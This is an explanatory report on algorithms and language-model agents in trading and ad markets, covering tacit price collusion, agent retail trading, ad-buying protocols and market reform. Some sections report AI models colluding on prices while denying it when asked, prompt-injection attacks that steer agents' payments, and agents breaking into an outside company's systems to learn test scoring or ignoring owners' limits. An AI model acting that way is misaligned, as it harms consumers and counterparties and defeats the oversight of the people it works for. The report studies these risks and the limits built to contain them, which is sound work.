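Here *α* sets how fast the program learns and *δ* sets how much future profit counts. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95, the old score is 10, the profit is 1 and the best score in the next situation is 12. The new score is 8.5 + 0.15 × 12.4 = 10.36. A price cut that brings a good profit now but usually leads to a price war will end up with a low score, because the scores in the next situation will be low.

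Calvano and colleagues measured collusion on a scale from 0% (normal competition) to 100% (the profit of a single monopolist). The programs reached 70–90%. When one program cut its price, the other punished it temporarily, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Without memory of past prices, the programs earned only slightly more than competition would predict. When they gave little weight to future profit, their score on the scale fell from over 80% to 16%. Both results suggest that the programs had learned a strategy that depends on the threat of punishment, rather than simply failing to learn to compete.

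In a typical case, the programs took 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour or ten days at one a second. Prices began to rise much earlier.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated share trading by learning programs that had some information about a share's true value. If traders with such information all trade heavily on it, the price soon reflects it and their advantage disappears. The programs earned more than they would have in competition, without communicating and without anyone intending it. According to an earlier abstract by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), this happens sometimes because the programs learn to punish each other and sometimes because of a bias in how they learn.

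The financial writer Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it requires both agreement and intent. His objection applies better to biased learning than to punishment, which economists have long treated as the mark of collusion. Other traders lose money from both, whether or not they are called collusion.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 into a market much like Calvano's. In each of 300 rounds, the model received the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself, and then set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer program.

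The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. In one, they repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, and total profits came close to a monopolist's with the first. When the researchers replaced some of the agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agents set higher prices in the next round, so the notes had at least some effect on prices. Fish and colleagues report that the main result held in February 2026 with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

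Bichler and colleagues tested pricing programs in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer, which makes collusion harder. Of 28 pairings of older learning programs, 25 ended with prices close to cost. Language models that saw the full price history and set a new price every round still kept prices high. But two language-model agents drifted towards competitive prices under a cheaper method, in which the model updated its list of probabilities only every 25 or 50 rounds, using a summary of past results. How a firm connects a model to the market can therefore matter as much as which model it chooses.

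Far simpler programs learned to collude in 2020, but language models can do so more easily. Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, whereas GPT-4 needed at most 300 and no special training. An agent's owner may also not know that it is colluding. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

Most of these experiments involve two sellers in a very simple market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticises earlier work for pitting nearly identical agents against each other, although Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the agents differed. In Calvano's experiments, collusion weakened as more firms joined but was still substantial with three or four. Fish and colleagues also found collusion in first-price auctions, where it means bidding too little. An ad exchange uses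 the same pricing rule, but bidders can't see one another's bids and there may be many of them, so it is much less certain that collusion would survive there.

### Instructions hidden in text

A language model reads both its owner's instructions and a stranger's web page as text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone who controls the page adds a sentence that looks like an instruction, and the agent may follow it.

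Bansal and colleagues tested whether a business could manipulate customers' agents by changing how one restaurant described itself. Some descriptions used ordinary tricks, such as fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning elsewhere. Others used prompt injection, either a fake system message telling the agents to choose that restaurant or a false alert that its competitors were under investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted but sometimes fell for the false alert. GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the dishonest restaurant when it used prompt injection.

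Older programs can also be deceived by the data they read. Sarao's false orders misled trading programs, and Methbot's false addresses misled ad bidders. But a deceived program still did its usual job, and the ad bidder's loss on each fake view was about a cent. A successful prompt injection can give an agent a new task, which it can then carry out with every tool it has. Newer models may resist more of these attacks, but even a low failure rate lets many succeed when there are enough attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 works and agents read ten million hostile pages, 1,000 attacks succeed.

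The more dependable defence is to limit what a deceived agent can do. A shopping agent that can pay only approved restaurants, up to $40, can't lose much to a forged message.

### Many customers, one model

Thousands of people may use agents built on the same model. If the model tends to buy whatever has just risen in price, all of those agents may do the same, without any coordination among their users.

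Something like this happened on DX Terminal Pro, where every agent used the same Qwen model. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. The average overlap between two agents' holdings also rose during the contest, from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 means they have no tokens in common and 1 means they hold the same ones. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 bursts of selling in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes.

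The agents did herd, but their shared model may not have been the main cause. They had only 12 tokens to choose from, and they also shared a screen layout, which strongly affected purchases in DXAP. No comparison group used a mixture of models. The repeated tests give some further reason for doubt, since two later Qwen models usually changed their answer when given the same situation again.

Traders crowded into the same positions long before language models. High-frequency firms rely on much the same four classes of signal, and many market makers stopped trading at the same time during the Flash Crash. But those firms wrote their programs separately. With language models, a pension fund, a retired teacher and a hedge fund could all depend on one company's model, and an update could change all their trading on the same day. To notice this, regulators would need to know which model each trader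 uses, and order messages don't normally include that.

### Actions outside the task

METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test had broken into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had given them that task. An ad-bidding program could not do anything similar, because it can only place bids.

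The trading record contains smaller departures from instructions. One DXAP agent opened 31 of 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Other agents traded far more often than their frequency slider allowed when their written strategy called for it.

Older software has exceeded its authority too. Knight's faulty server went far beyond an account limit that nobody had connected to it. The remedy in both cases is to enforce the limit outside the program that makes the decisions. DX's experience supports this. The firm tried to make its agents more careful by telling them to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position by force. Agents that did the calculation took positions of the same size as before and had them forcibly closed more often (5.8% of positions, against 1.2% for the rest). A limit in the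 order software would have applied whether or not the agent heeded the warning.

These limits are easiest to enforce when an agent has only one way to act. All of a broker's orders go through systems that can check them before they reach the market. An agent that also has a browser, an email account and permission to run code can cause harm without placing an order, so each of those tools needs its own limits.

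## What language-model agents now do in trading and advertising

Language-model agents are slower and more expensive to run than older bidding and trading programs, so they should mostly plan and give instructions while the older programs keep placing bids and orders. Advertising has developed roughly this way so far, but in share trading some private investors also let an agent pick individual trades. The evidence comes mainly from product announcements, demonstrations and small surveys, and hardly any of it measures how much money agents trade or spend.

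### What a retail broker lets an agent do

Robinhood (2026), a US broker for private investors, opened its service to customers' own AI agents on 27 May. The customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models operate other companies' software. The customer then opens a separate account, and the agent can trade only with the money in it.

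The agent can see much more than it can trade. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Someone who gives an agent $500 to buy shares risks $500 on its trades, but may share their entire Robinhood order history with the company that runs the model.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten commands soon after the launch. Seven look up information such as share prices or past orders. One simulates an order and returns any warnings, one places an order, and one cancels an order. None moves money out of the account, so an agent misled by a hostile web page could not use them to pay a stranger, though it could still buy a share that the stranger wanted to sell.

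At first, Robinhood let agents trade only shares. It has since added options and cryptocurrency, according to Finder. Someone who buys shares outright can lose no more than the purchase price, but Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. The separate account would be a weaker safeguard if an agent could use those strategies.

Customers can tell an outside agent to place orders without asking them to confirm. Robinhood has also added agents that run inside its app. Its *Put institutional power to work* describes approval of each trade as the default setting. At the end of October 2026, an option to let agents trade continuously or on a schedule was still "coming soon".

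Like other limits on agents, an approval step is more dependable if the broker's software enforces it than if the customer tells the agent to ask first. At launch, Robinhood said that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate", which sounds like the weaker arrangement. On the same day, it announced a credit card for agents with a firmer control, a spending limit that only the customer can change.

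Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for every trade. The company says it does not supervise or audit outside agents, and warns that their strategies may be hard to stop in real time. Customers are notified of each trade and can disconnect an agent with one tap, but these controls help only if they are paying attention.

### Which decisions the agents make

One instruction Robinhood suggests customers might give an agent is to buy $100 of a share whenever it falls by 2% or more in a day. The customer has chosen the method, and the agent only has to recognise when to act, which ordinary software could also do. Another suggested instruction is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The customer still sets the objective, but the agent chooses the companies and the amounts, so it decides strategy as well as execution.

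A Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times describes three people who use agents. Colin Edsman, a hairstylist, runs several Claude agents from his laptop. One scans the market for promising shares, another checks his positions before the close, and a third writes a weekly report. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor, uses an agent built on OpenAI's Codex that searches records of options trading for large, aggressive trades, scores them, checks the best one against a list of conditions, and buys. Angel Gutierrez, a full-time options trader, built an agent that scores his contracts to decide when to sell. He called it "a software version of me with no emotions", which suggests the method is largely his own.

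These agents both plan and make execution decisions. Older programs take over only after an agent sends the order, as they would if a customer had tapped "buy".

Agents can do this because a private investor may need only a few decisions a day, but even a few can be expensive for a small account. At 49 cents each, the highest price in DX's test, seven decisions every trading day would cost about $860 a year, or 29% of a $3,000 account. At two cents each, they would cost about $35 a year.

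### How much retail trading agents do

Moomoo, another retail broker, began offering agent trading in April 2026. Neil McDonald, its US chief executive, estimated that agents could execute about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year. This is a company's forecast about its own new product. The share of customers using agents could be much smaller than 20%. If customers with agents traded ten times as much as the others, 2.4% of customers would produce 20% of the volume.

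Robinhood (2026) reported $325 billion of share trading for October 2026, 2% more than a year earlier. The company breaks trading down only by product, so how much came from agents is unknown. The total shows no sign of a jump five months after the launch, but agents may have made trades that customers would otherwise have made themselves.

The success stories are weak evidence too. Ahrens said his account at Public, another broker that people use with agents, grew from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. He also said that one trade, in two options contracts on the chip maker Micron, returned more than 500%. If those contracts cost $800, that trade earned more than $4,000 of the $5,000 gain, so one lucky purchase could explain most of it.

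In a less encouraging National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited in the same article, researchers asked AI models for a general investment strategy. The models recommended concentrated portfolios of highly valued companies with heavy media coverage, and these portfolios did not appear to do better than passive benchmarks. Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader who researches AI and financial markets, worries that agents reading the same public data will crowd into similar positions. Professional funds did this before 2007, when several rushed to sell at once and suffered heavy losses.

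### Professional traders and legislators

Professional traders expect a slower change. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported in November that they see two obstacles, the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. The traders are predicting the future of their own jobs, so they have as much at stake as McDonald does.

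Their reasons are still plausible. Edsman risks his own money, whereas a pension fund's manager must answer to others for a loss. The fund already has an execution program that splits up its orders cheaply, so an agent would have to improve on that program or on the staff who supervise it. Relationships may matter most for very large sales. A dealer who trusts the fund might agree by phone to buy the whole block, which would keep the order hidden from the rest of the market. McDonald's forecast could still come true, because it concerns only private investors at one broker.

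Some US legislators think the retail services need more scrutiny. Jarvis (2026) reported in June that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee had written to Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, to ask for the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice provided through AI agents. Their concerns included investor protection, brokers' duties and the accountability of AI developers. The letter changed no rules, and Democrats could not compel the SEC to act because they were in the minority in the House.

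Suppose a Robinhood customer tells an agent to sell half of her shares in a company, and it sells all of them. Her instruction was clear, and Robinhood carried out a valid order. The mistake came from a model that another company built. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the loss. Robinhood says its staff can compare what she asked for with what the agent did and help resolve a dispute, but it does not promise to pay. The SEC's market access rule is unlikely to help either, because the order would break no credit limit and might not look erroneous.

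### Two sets of standards for advertising agents

An ad-buying agent must deal with many sellers, so the industry needs a shared way for agents to exchange requests. *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes two competing proposals.

Six companies, including Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic, launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025. It defines nine tasks for finding ad space, creating a campaign, managing the ads and improving the results. The car maker's agent could ask the recipe site's agent what space it has, book a month beside the family recipes and supply the ads. They would be arranging a whole campaign, so they would not need to finish within 100 milliseconds.

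IAB Tech Lab prefers to adapt the standards that the industry already uses. Its Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP) include formats for direct sales, private deals and bids, with the bids based on OpenRTB. Its software kits for buyers arrange agents in three tiers:

- The top agent divides the budget.
- Below it, specialist agents each handle one channel, such as television or mobile apps.
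- At the bottom, other agents do the research, carry out purchases and report on them.

A Tech Lab registry lists agent services that have passed a check, and it had ten entries in March 2026.

Digiday's *AdCP vs. IAB Tech Lab* presents the two as different philosophies and says it was unclear how compatible they were. Companies don't necessarily have to choose between them, since PubMatic helped launch AdCP and also endorsed the roadmap that IAB Tech Lab published in January 2026.

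The disagreement may have delayed adoption. MediaPost's *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (2026), a commentary from July, found some adoption but said a debate over standards had slowed it. Later that month, MediaPost's *Tech Lab Updates Agentic Protocols, Releases AAMP 2.3* (2026) reported an update meant to help agents move into production. None of this measures how much agents are used, because companies can publish standards and register agents before anyone buys an ad with them.

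### Fitting an agent into a 100-millisecond auction

One part of AAMP, the Agentic RTB Framework, runs another company's code inside the real-time auction system, which avoids most of the delay of sending bid requests across the network. Rijo's description implies the following steps.

1. The other company supplies its code in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run.
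2. During an auction, the container exchanges compact messages with the orchestrator, the software in charge.
3. The container declares what it intends to do and any changes that it wants to make to the auction.
4. The orchestrator accepts or rejects the changes.

The container can communicate only with the orchestrator. This protects the data in the bid request, but it also stops the code from calling a language model in a distant data centre during the auction, so any model would have to run inside the container.

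IAB Tech Lab claims that the framework cuts latency by 90%. If that cut network travel time from 40 milliseconds to four, the code would have 36 more milliseconds to calculate. The extra time could help an ordinary prediction model, but most language models would still be too slow.

The framework is meant to let large language models take part in real-time auctions. For now, they would probably do so indirectly, by writing rules for faster code. In this part of the market, the work seems to be divided between planning agents and older bidding programs, as expected.

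### A television deal, step by step

In January 2026, the US broadcaster NBCUniversal released a video of agents arranging a television campaign. It worked with the ad agency RPA, the technology company Newton Research and its own supply-side platform, FreeWheel. The table is based on StreamTV Insider's *Agentic AI comes into play for CTV ad planning, buying*.

| Step | What happened | Who decided |
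|---|---|---|
| 1 | RPA set the strategy, using the advertiser's goals and lessons from past campaigns | People |
| 2 | RPA's agent described the campaign to NBCUniversal's agent and asked for a proposal | Agent |
| 3 | NBCUniversal's agent checked what space was available and offered several options | Agent |
| 4 | RPA compared the options and chose a direction | The agency |
| 5 | RPA's agent asked for more detail, and NBCUniversal's agent recommended how to split the money between broadcast and streaming | Agents |
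| 6 | RPA confirmed that the plan matched its goals | The agency |
| 7 | The buyer reviewed the terms, the requirements for the ads and other key details, then approved the purchase | People |
| 8 | NBCUniversal's system created the order | Software, after the approval |

StreamTV Insider credits two of the choices to the agency as a whole, so an agent may have helped with them. People clearly set the objective and approved the purchase. The agents did part of the strategy work by proposing which programmes to use and how to divide the money.

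The agents in the video did work that sales staff and agency buyers normally do through calls, emails and spreadsheets. They did not replace a bidding program, and NBCUniversal's existing order system still recorded the purchase. The companies said an agency could complete such a purchase in seconds, but a person would need longer than that to read the contract terms properly.

The video was a demonstration and didn't test whether agents buy better advertising. The partners also announced a live campaign for early 2026 that would include football playoff games, but the announcement doesn't show how well the campaign worked. In October, IBC's *Call my agent* (2026) reported that executives from FreeWheel and two other companies thought the industry was only beginning to understand how agents would fit into buying and selling premium video. FreeWheel took part in the January demonstration,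 so its caution is fairly strong evidence that such deals were not yet routine.

Companies that give agents direct access to ad-buying systems also limit what the agents can do. Rijo describes 29 functions that the buying platform Adform offers to agents, all of which only read data. The social network X offers 23, ten of which can change a live advertising account. Any campaign that an agent creates on X starts paused, so creating it doesn't immediately spend money.

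### What advertisers report

Rijo compares these services using a four-level scale from the OECD. At the first level, the system only recommends an action. At the second, it proposes one and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless a person intervenes, and at the fourth, it acts alone. Rijo judges that nearly every advertising service released so far belongs to the first two levels. This is a journalist's assessment rather than a count, but a survey by the trade body IAB Europe gives it some support.

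Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it* reports the results of the 2026 survey, which had 50 respondents. Most questions went to only some of them.

| Question | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI for marketing | 50 | 86% |
| Uses AI for reports and analysis | 29 | 76% |
| Uses AI to optimise programmatic campaigns | 29 | 59% |
| Uses AI for agentic buying and selling | 29 | 38% |
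| Has no agentic system in everyday use, or one at the two lowest levels of autonomy | 47 | 77% (36 respondents) |

The 38% is only 11 respondents. Even if everyone surveyed had been a random sample of the industry, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. The figure also counts respondents rather than spending, so a company that let an agent buy one small campaign could count as much as one that used agents every day.

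Of the 47 respondents, 36 reported little or no agent autonomy. Some of them had no agentic system in everyday use, and others directed an agent or planned alongside it. The other 11 (23%) reported more autonomy. Technology companies reported more autonomy than agencies and advertisers did, which might mean that the companies selling these systems are ahead of their customers, but the groups were too small to be sure.

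Respondents expected faster progress over the next year. About 30% thought agents would become a main way of buying and selling ads in some markets, while 28% expected regular use on a smaller scale and 18% expected little everyday use. Those who rated AI in their current advertising operations gave it an average of 2.76 out of five. Of the 29 respondents who explained how they evaluated AI tools, 69% chose efficiency and 21% chose better audiences or more accurate targeting. Five had no formal way of measuring the results.

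The survey also raises doubts about how well people will supervise agents that do buy ads. Of 38 respondents whose organisations provide AI training, only nine said the training covers how to check an agent's actions and when to intervene. Someone without this training may approve a purchase without knowing which details to question.

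## Who benefits from the automated markets and who can change their rules

Who benefits from a market and who can change its rules are separate questions that need separate evidence. A pension fund may pay far less to sell shares than it did thirty years ago, yet have no say in how the exchange matches orders. Conversely, a publisher may help win a court case about ad auctions and still earn less every year.

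An attempt to change a market's rules may fail because the software acts too fast for anyone to step in, because competition punishes the firm that changes first, or because the market's owners profit from the existing rules. Only the first of these causes comes with automation. Nasdaq's dealers, for example, were protecting their 25-cent gap between buying and selling prices when people still handled trades by telephone.

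### What investors gained

The spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, is the usual measure of the cost of trading immediately. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used a change at the NYSE to test whether algorithms narrow it. In 2003 the exchange began to update its published prices automatically, first for a few shares and then for the rest over several months, so algorithmic trading became easier in some shares before others. More algorithmic trading narrowed spreads in large companies' shares, but the benefit for small companies' shares was much less clear.

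Someone who sells immediately gives up about half the spread. On the pension fund's 200,000 shares, that comes to $25,000 with a 25-cent spread and $1,000 with a one-cent spread. Algorithms did not cause the whole difference, since the SEC had also forced exchanges to allow one-cent price steps. A sale of that size also pushes the price down, a cost the spread doesn't include. Still, the fund is probably much better off than it was under the old dealers.

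Part of the remaining cost comes from the race to trade against stale quotes, because market makers recover their losses by widening spreads for everyone. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured this cost in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using about nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including orders and cancellations that arrived too late. Ordinary order-book data omit these failed messages, so researchers can't use them to tell whether anyone competed with the winner of a race.

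A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted five to ten microseconds, and they made up about a fifth of all trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half the minimum price step, but together the races cost investors roughly 0.5 basis points, or £5 for every £100,000 traded. That would be $500 on the pension fund's $10 million sale.

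Aquilina and colleagues estimated that trading would cost 17% less without these races, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange, so it is much less certain than the count of races. Both figures are consistent with the fund having gained from automation overall. It pays less to trade than it used to, but more than it would under a different matching rule.

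### When algorithms keep the gain

Narrow spreads don't prove that traders are better off. Measuring that requires knowing what each share is worth to each trader, which nobody can observe on a real exchange. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) avoided this problem by using a laboratory market in which they assigned the values themselves.

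Participants traded an asset that would turn out to have either a high or a low value, and some had reasons to value it more than others did. Partway through, a public announcement revealed information about the value. Participants knew when the news would come in some markets but not in others. One trader had more cash and more of the asset than the rest. A person played this role in the baseline and a program played it in the other markets, so the number of traders stayed the same. The program was either passive, posting offers as a market maker does, or aggressive, accepting offers that people had posted, including ones that the news had made stale.

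Corgnet and colleagues defined welfare as the total payoff of all traders, programs included.

| Market | Share of the possible gains from trade that traders achieved | Effect on the average human trader |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 35% | Baseline |
| With a passive algorithm | 60% | No change |
| With an aggressive algorithm | 43% (no reliable difference from the baseline) | Earned less |

Suppose a share is worth $40 to its owner and $60 to somebody else. If the two never agree on a price, nobody gains. A program that buys at $41 and sells at $59 produces a total gain of $20, but keeps $18 of it. In the experiment, the passive program kept nearly all of the extra gain. The aggressive program added little or nothing to the total and took its profit from people who couldn't withdraw their offers in time. It was also 49% more profitable than the passive program, so a firm free to choose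 would have good reason to run it.

The conventional measures didn't reveal this. With either program, prices were less volatile and tracked the asset's true value more closely, and the passive program also narrowed the spread. Participants who scored low on a test of careful reasoning did benefit, earning more when a program was present, while those who scored high earned less. The difference between the groups' median payoffs fell from 15% to 6%.

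Each laboratory market had only one program, so no other program could undercut it. On a real exchange, a second market maker could bid $45 and offer $55, and the owner and buyer would then keep half of the $20. Such competition is probably why spreads on real exchanges fell to a cent. The experiment also left out the cost of developing the programs. Its result therefore applies best where only one or two firms have capable software, whether for trading particular shares or in future markets of AI agents.

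### What an advertiser's dollar buys

Advertisers have checked where their money goes more thoroughly than pension funds have. A 2023 study by the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, tracked $123 million of spending by 21 companies across 35.5 billion impressions on the open web. Of each dollar that entered a buying platform, 36 cents paid for an ad that a person had a fair chance of seeing on an acceptable site.

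Part of the rest went to made-for-advertising sites, which exist only to carry ads. Their owners typically buy cheap traffic and crowd each page with ad space. According to Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality*, these sites took 15% of the money in 2023 and supplied 21% of the impressions. Bidding programs bought space on them because it was cheap and scored well on simple measures, such as whether the ad was on screen.

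The latest ANA figures cover the third quarter of 2026, when 102 companies contributed data on $175.5 million of spending.

| Where each dollar went | 2023 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees, mainly to buying and selling platforms | 29 cents | 28.5 cents |
| Ad space that failed a quality test or that nobody could measure | 35 cents | 28.5 cents |
| Ads that passed every test | 36 cents | 43.1 cents |

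Made-for-advertising sites now take only 0.4% of ad spending. Advertisers cut that share without slowing the auctions, largely by refusing to buy from such sites once they knew about them. Fees hardly changed. They fell to 23.7% at the end of 2025 but rose in each of the next three quarters, mostly because buying platforms charged more.

The biggest loss apart from fees is now ad space that nobody can measure, at 19.1%. Internet television is a large part of the problem because it accounts for 41.6% of the spending, and almost a quarter of that can't be checked. Those ads may have reached real viewers, but advertisers have no independent way to tell. The 0.1% that ANA attributes to fake traffic covers only the fakes that somebody detected.

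These figures are better as a snapshot than as a trend. The 2023 study covered only the open web, while the later ones include television. ANA (2025) reported 47.1% for the third quarter of 2025, yet Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) called 45.1% a record the following August, so the measure or the sample had probably changed. Fiducia supplies the data and also sells this sort of analysis. Companies that share their records are also likely to be more careful than average.

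Cheap ads can be poor value for the advertisers who buy them. In the second quarter of 2026, the weaker half of Fiducia's advertisers paid $6.55 per thousand impressions and the stronger half paid $7.90. Counting only the impressions that passed Fiducia's tests, the weaker half paid $13.80 per thousand and the stronger half paid $11.94.

### What publishers earn and visitors give away

Publishers receive more than the 43.1 cents of each dollar that measure what the advertiser gets. A site is still paid for an ad at the bottom of a page that nobody scrolls down to see, even though that ad doesn't count toward the 43.1 cents. If fees take 28.5 cents, up to 71.5 cents go to publishers. In 2023 some of that went to made-for-advertising sites instead of newspapers or recipe sites.

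The recipe site can also lose money to the exchange. Google's exchange, AdX, charges publishers 20%. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports testimony from an expert for the government's side that the fee would fall to about 16.6%, in line with rivals, if Google dropped one of the pricing rules discussed below. On a $4 bid, that would raise the publisher's income from $3.20 to about $3.34 per thousand.

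Publishers often say that they need personal data to survive because advertisers pay more for a visitor they recognise, but how much more is disputed. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of targeting earned 52% less. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) studied a large media company's sales and found that, after allowing for other differences between visitors and pages, an identifying cookie raised the publisher's revenue by only about 4%. If a site earns $4 from a thousand recognisable visitors, a thousand anonymous ones would bring in $1.92 by the first estimate and $3.85 by the second.

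In either case, the visitor gives up information. *The Biggest Data Breach* (Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 2022) estimates that real-time bidding broadcasts the average American's online activity or location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. The council campaigns against the practice. Its figures are counts of broadcasts, and one company may receive many of them. But nobody disputes that companies receive the data whether or not they bid.

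Visitors get the recipe for free, and some may think that a fair exchange for their data. But they can't easily judge, because they can't see which companies received the data or what those companies did with it.

### Slowing down the speed race

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed frequent batch auctions to end the race to trade on stale quotes. Under this new matching rule, an exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry out all possible trades at a single price.

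When index futures jumped, the market maker's offer of $50.01 became five cents too cheap. Under the present rule, the first order to arrive gets the shares at that price. In a batch auction, the market maker can usually withdraw the offer before the period ends. If it fails to, several fast firms will probably want the shares and have to compete on price. If one bids $50.03 and another $50.05, most of the gain goes back to the market maker. Being a microsecond faster helps only if the news arrives in the last microsecond of the period, which happens one time in 100,000 when periods last 100,000 microseconds.

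In a laboratory test that Corgnet and colleagues cite, batch auctions improved prices and made trading easier in markets that included algorithms. Yet no major exchange has replaced its main market with batch auctions. Cboe, which runs exchanges in Europe and the United States, introduced short auctions in Europe in 2015 and later obtained the SEC's permission for a US version. These auctions operate alongside continuous trading. In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its auctions, which ran every few seconds, with continuous trading.

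The trading venue IEX chose a smaller change. It passes incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds, but its own software receives other exchanges' prices without that delay. If an investor has left an order at IEX to trade halfway between the best buying and selling prices in the national market, and those prices jump, IEX can update the order's price before a fast firm's order to trade at the old price gets through the coil.

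This "speed bump" doesn't protect an ordinary fixed offer, because the market maker's cancellation goes through the same coil as everyone else's orders. In 2020 IEX therefore added an order type that changes price automatically when a formula predicts that the market is about to move. Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trading firm, challenged the SEC's approval of it in court and lost in 2022.

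The SEC approved IEX as a full exchange in 2016, over objections from some established exchanges and trading firms. Since then IEX has generally handled only about 2–3% of US share trading. The NYSE copied IEX's delay on one of its smaller exchanges in 2017 and removed it two years later. In 2020 the SEC rejected a Cboe exchange's proposal to delay only the orders that take existing offers. This would have given market makers stronger protection, but the SEC considered it unfair to other traders.

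Competition better explains why these proposals failed than the speed of the programs does. Traders prefer to send orders where others already trade, so a new design starts with few customers and has trouble attracting more. None of the proposals failed because the programs were too fast to control, since an exchange writes its own matching engine and can use a coil of fibre to slow the fastest firm's orders as easily as the slowest's.

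Exchange owners' interests probably matter as much. Budish, Lee and Shim argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges now earn little from trading fees and a great deal from selling speed through co-location and fast data. An exchange that ended the race for speed would make those products less valuable. Their model predicts that investors as a whole would gain a lot from a better market design, but an established exchange might lose by adopting it. IEX fits this prediction, since it was a newcomer with no such income to protect.

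### How critics brought high-frequency trading under control

Rules did change in other ways. Marti and colleagues used 1,512 newspaper articles, transcripts of nine congressional hearings, and 39 interviews to study the people who tried to restrain high-frequency trading in the United States between 2009 and 2016. They use the term "custodians" for the people who defended fair treatment of small investors.

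The public argument over automated trading began in July 2009, when the FBI arrested Sergey Aleynikov, a former Goldman Sachs programmer accused of stealing trading code, and newspapers started to ask what the code was for. Prominent senators and commentators then attacked the trading as unfair, though few of them understood it. A former senator told researchers that "nobody knew what was going on" and that regulators had no tools to monitor the market. A former CFTC commissioner said that lawmakers had not instructed regulators to deal with automated trading. The trading firms, many of them small, mostly kept quiet, and 77% of newspaper evaluations of the trading were purely negative.

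Marti and colleagues describe the eventual result as an envelope, a set of limits around software that leaves the code itself alone. It had three layers:

- a public standard, fairness to small investors, for judging the effects of the trading
- formal rules about what may go into and come out of the programs
- changes in how people used the programs in practice

Specialists worked out why the automated trading harmed small investors, regulators used their legal powers, and some reformers created new trading venues. No one had to understand the whole system. For example, the market access rule requires brokers to block orders above a credit limit, and their software can do this without analyzing why a program sent the order.

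The study shows that people could restrain programs too fast for them to follow. It can't show how often such efforts succeed, because the researchers chose this case partly for its success. The success was also limited. High-frequency trading stopped being a public scandal, but it still made up about half of US share trading in 2018, and the races that Aquilina and colleagues counted in London took place in the same period.

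The custodians of these markets were also choosing between human interests. Some critics wanted rules that favoured pension funds and other large investors, but they lost to those who put small private investors first. A retired teacher's own trades on an app therefore had stronger defenders than trades by the teacher's pension fund. People decided whose complaints would count, although the speed of the machines made the problem harder to see.

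### The Google ad technology case

Google runs much of the system for trading online ads, including the leading ad server for publishers (DFP), the AdX exchange and widely used buying tools. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued the company, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that it had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for exchanges, and had unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. She rejected a third claim, about tools for advertisers.

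Publishers testified that they had to use Google's ad server, DFP, because nothing else gave them full access to the advertisers on Google's ad exchange, AdX. *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains how Google used that position. Under a practice called Last Look, AdX could see the winning bid from other exchanges before making its own. If a rival bid $3.00 per thousand impressions, AdX could win with $3.01, even if its advertiser would have paid $4. Google later imposed Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from offsetting its advantages by setting a higher minimum price on AdX than on other exchanges.

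The government asked for a break-up. In September 2026 Brinkema refused, and ordered changes in conduct instead.

| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Google sells AdX | No |
| Google publishes the code that picks the winning ad in DFP | No, but it must explain the method and supply the candidate prices for each ad |
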